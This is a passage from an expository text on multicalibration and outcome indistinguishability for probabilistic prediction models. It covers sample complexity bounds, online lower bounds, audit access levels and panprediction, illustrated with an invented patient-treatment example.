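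The example reached the true probabilities by luck. Suppose the doctors treated 80% of patients with exactly one of the two facts and 20% of everyone else. They would then treat half of all patients, half of those with A, and half of those with B. A model that gave everyone 0.5 would be multicalibrated for all three groups but off by 0.3 for every patient. The error would show up only in a finer group, such as patients with both facts.

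### How much data multicalibration needs

For almost a decade, it was unclear how much data multicalibration requires. If ε is the accepted average gap between outputs and event frequencies, ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε² cases, because giving everyone the overall event rate is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. For an average gap of 0.01, that is on the order of a million cases instead of ten thousand. The proof constructs groups that rule out coarse models, so a multicalibrated model has to estimate p(X) itself accurately.

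With a fixed number of groups, the rate returns to 1/ε², because k overlapping groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and the researcher can count events in each one. But ten groups can create 1,024 cells, so this helps little in a small study.

Forecasters who predict one case at a time face a similar gap. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) allows any sequence of outcomes, including one designed to mislead the forecaster. Such a sequence can force the total multicalibration error over T cases up to the order of T^(2/3), or about 0.01 per case after a million cases, whereas ordinary calibration error can be kept lower. Three non-overlapping groups are enough for this if group membership can depend on the forecast.

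### Tests that compare real and simulated outcomes

A model that outputs probabilities can simulate outcomes by drawing each person's outcome with the predicted probability. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) study whether tests can distinguish these simulated outcomes from real ones. Each test takes a person and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. A model is outcome indistinguishable for a given class of tests if every test in the class accepts real and simulated outcomes at nearly the same rate.

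One test accepts patients who have B and receive the treatment. In the invented population, it accepts 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% of real patients. When treatment is simulated from the coarse model, it accepts 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 25%. A test that uses only A and treatment status accepts real and simulated patients at the same rate.

How much a test can find also depends on its access to the model. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival, and distinguish four levels of access:

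- The board sees only patients and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients.
- It can ask for predictions for any other patient it likes.
- It can read the program's code.

In the example of the overconfident model, a test can detect the overconfidence if it sees the predictions. A test that accepts every treated patient accepts half of all patients both in reality and in simulation, because the model's errors cancel. A test that accepts only treated patients with an output of 0.9 accepts 20% of all patients in reality and 22.5% in simulation. Dwork and colleagues prove that indistinguishability at this level of access is essentially the same as multicalibration, with groups in place of tests. At the two highest levels, a model that passes may have to be far more complicated than the tests. Dwork and colleagues see this as a scientific argument for letting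 auditors query the risk-scoring programs that courts use, instead of only showing them past predictions.

*Panprediction* (2025) requires that, within each group, acting on the model's probabilities gives the same average loss with real outcomes as with simulated ones, for many kinds of loss at once. The coarse model does not meet this requirement for the pharmacist with a threshold of 0.35. Among patients with B, its probabilities imply an average gain of 0.175 per patient, in units of b + h, but the actual gain is 0.225.

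A model can pass every test in a class and still differ from p(X). Dwork and colleagues give the example of a population where half the events are certain, half are impossible, and no efficient computation can tell which are which. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, whatever data the testers collect. Its prediction is off by 0.5 for each person, but no efficient computation can produce better predictions.
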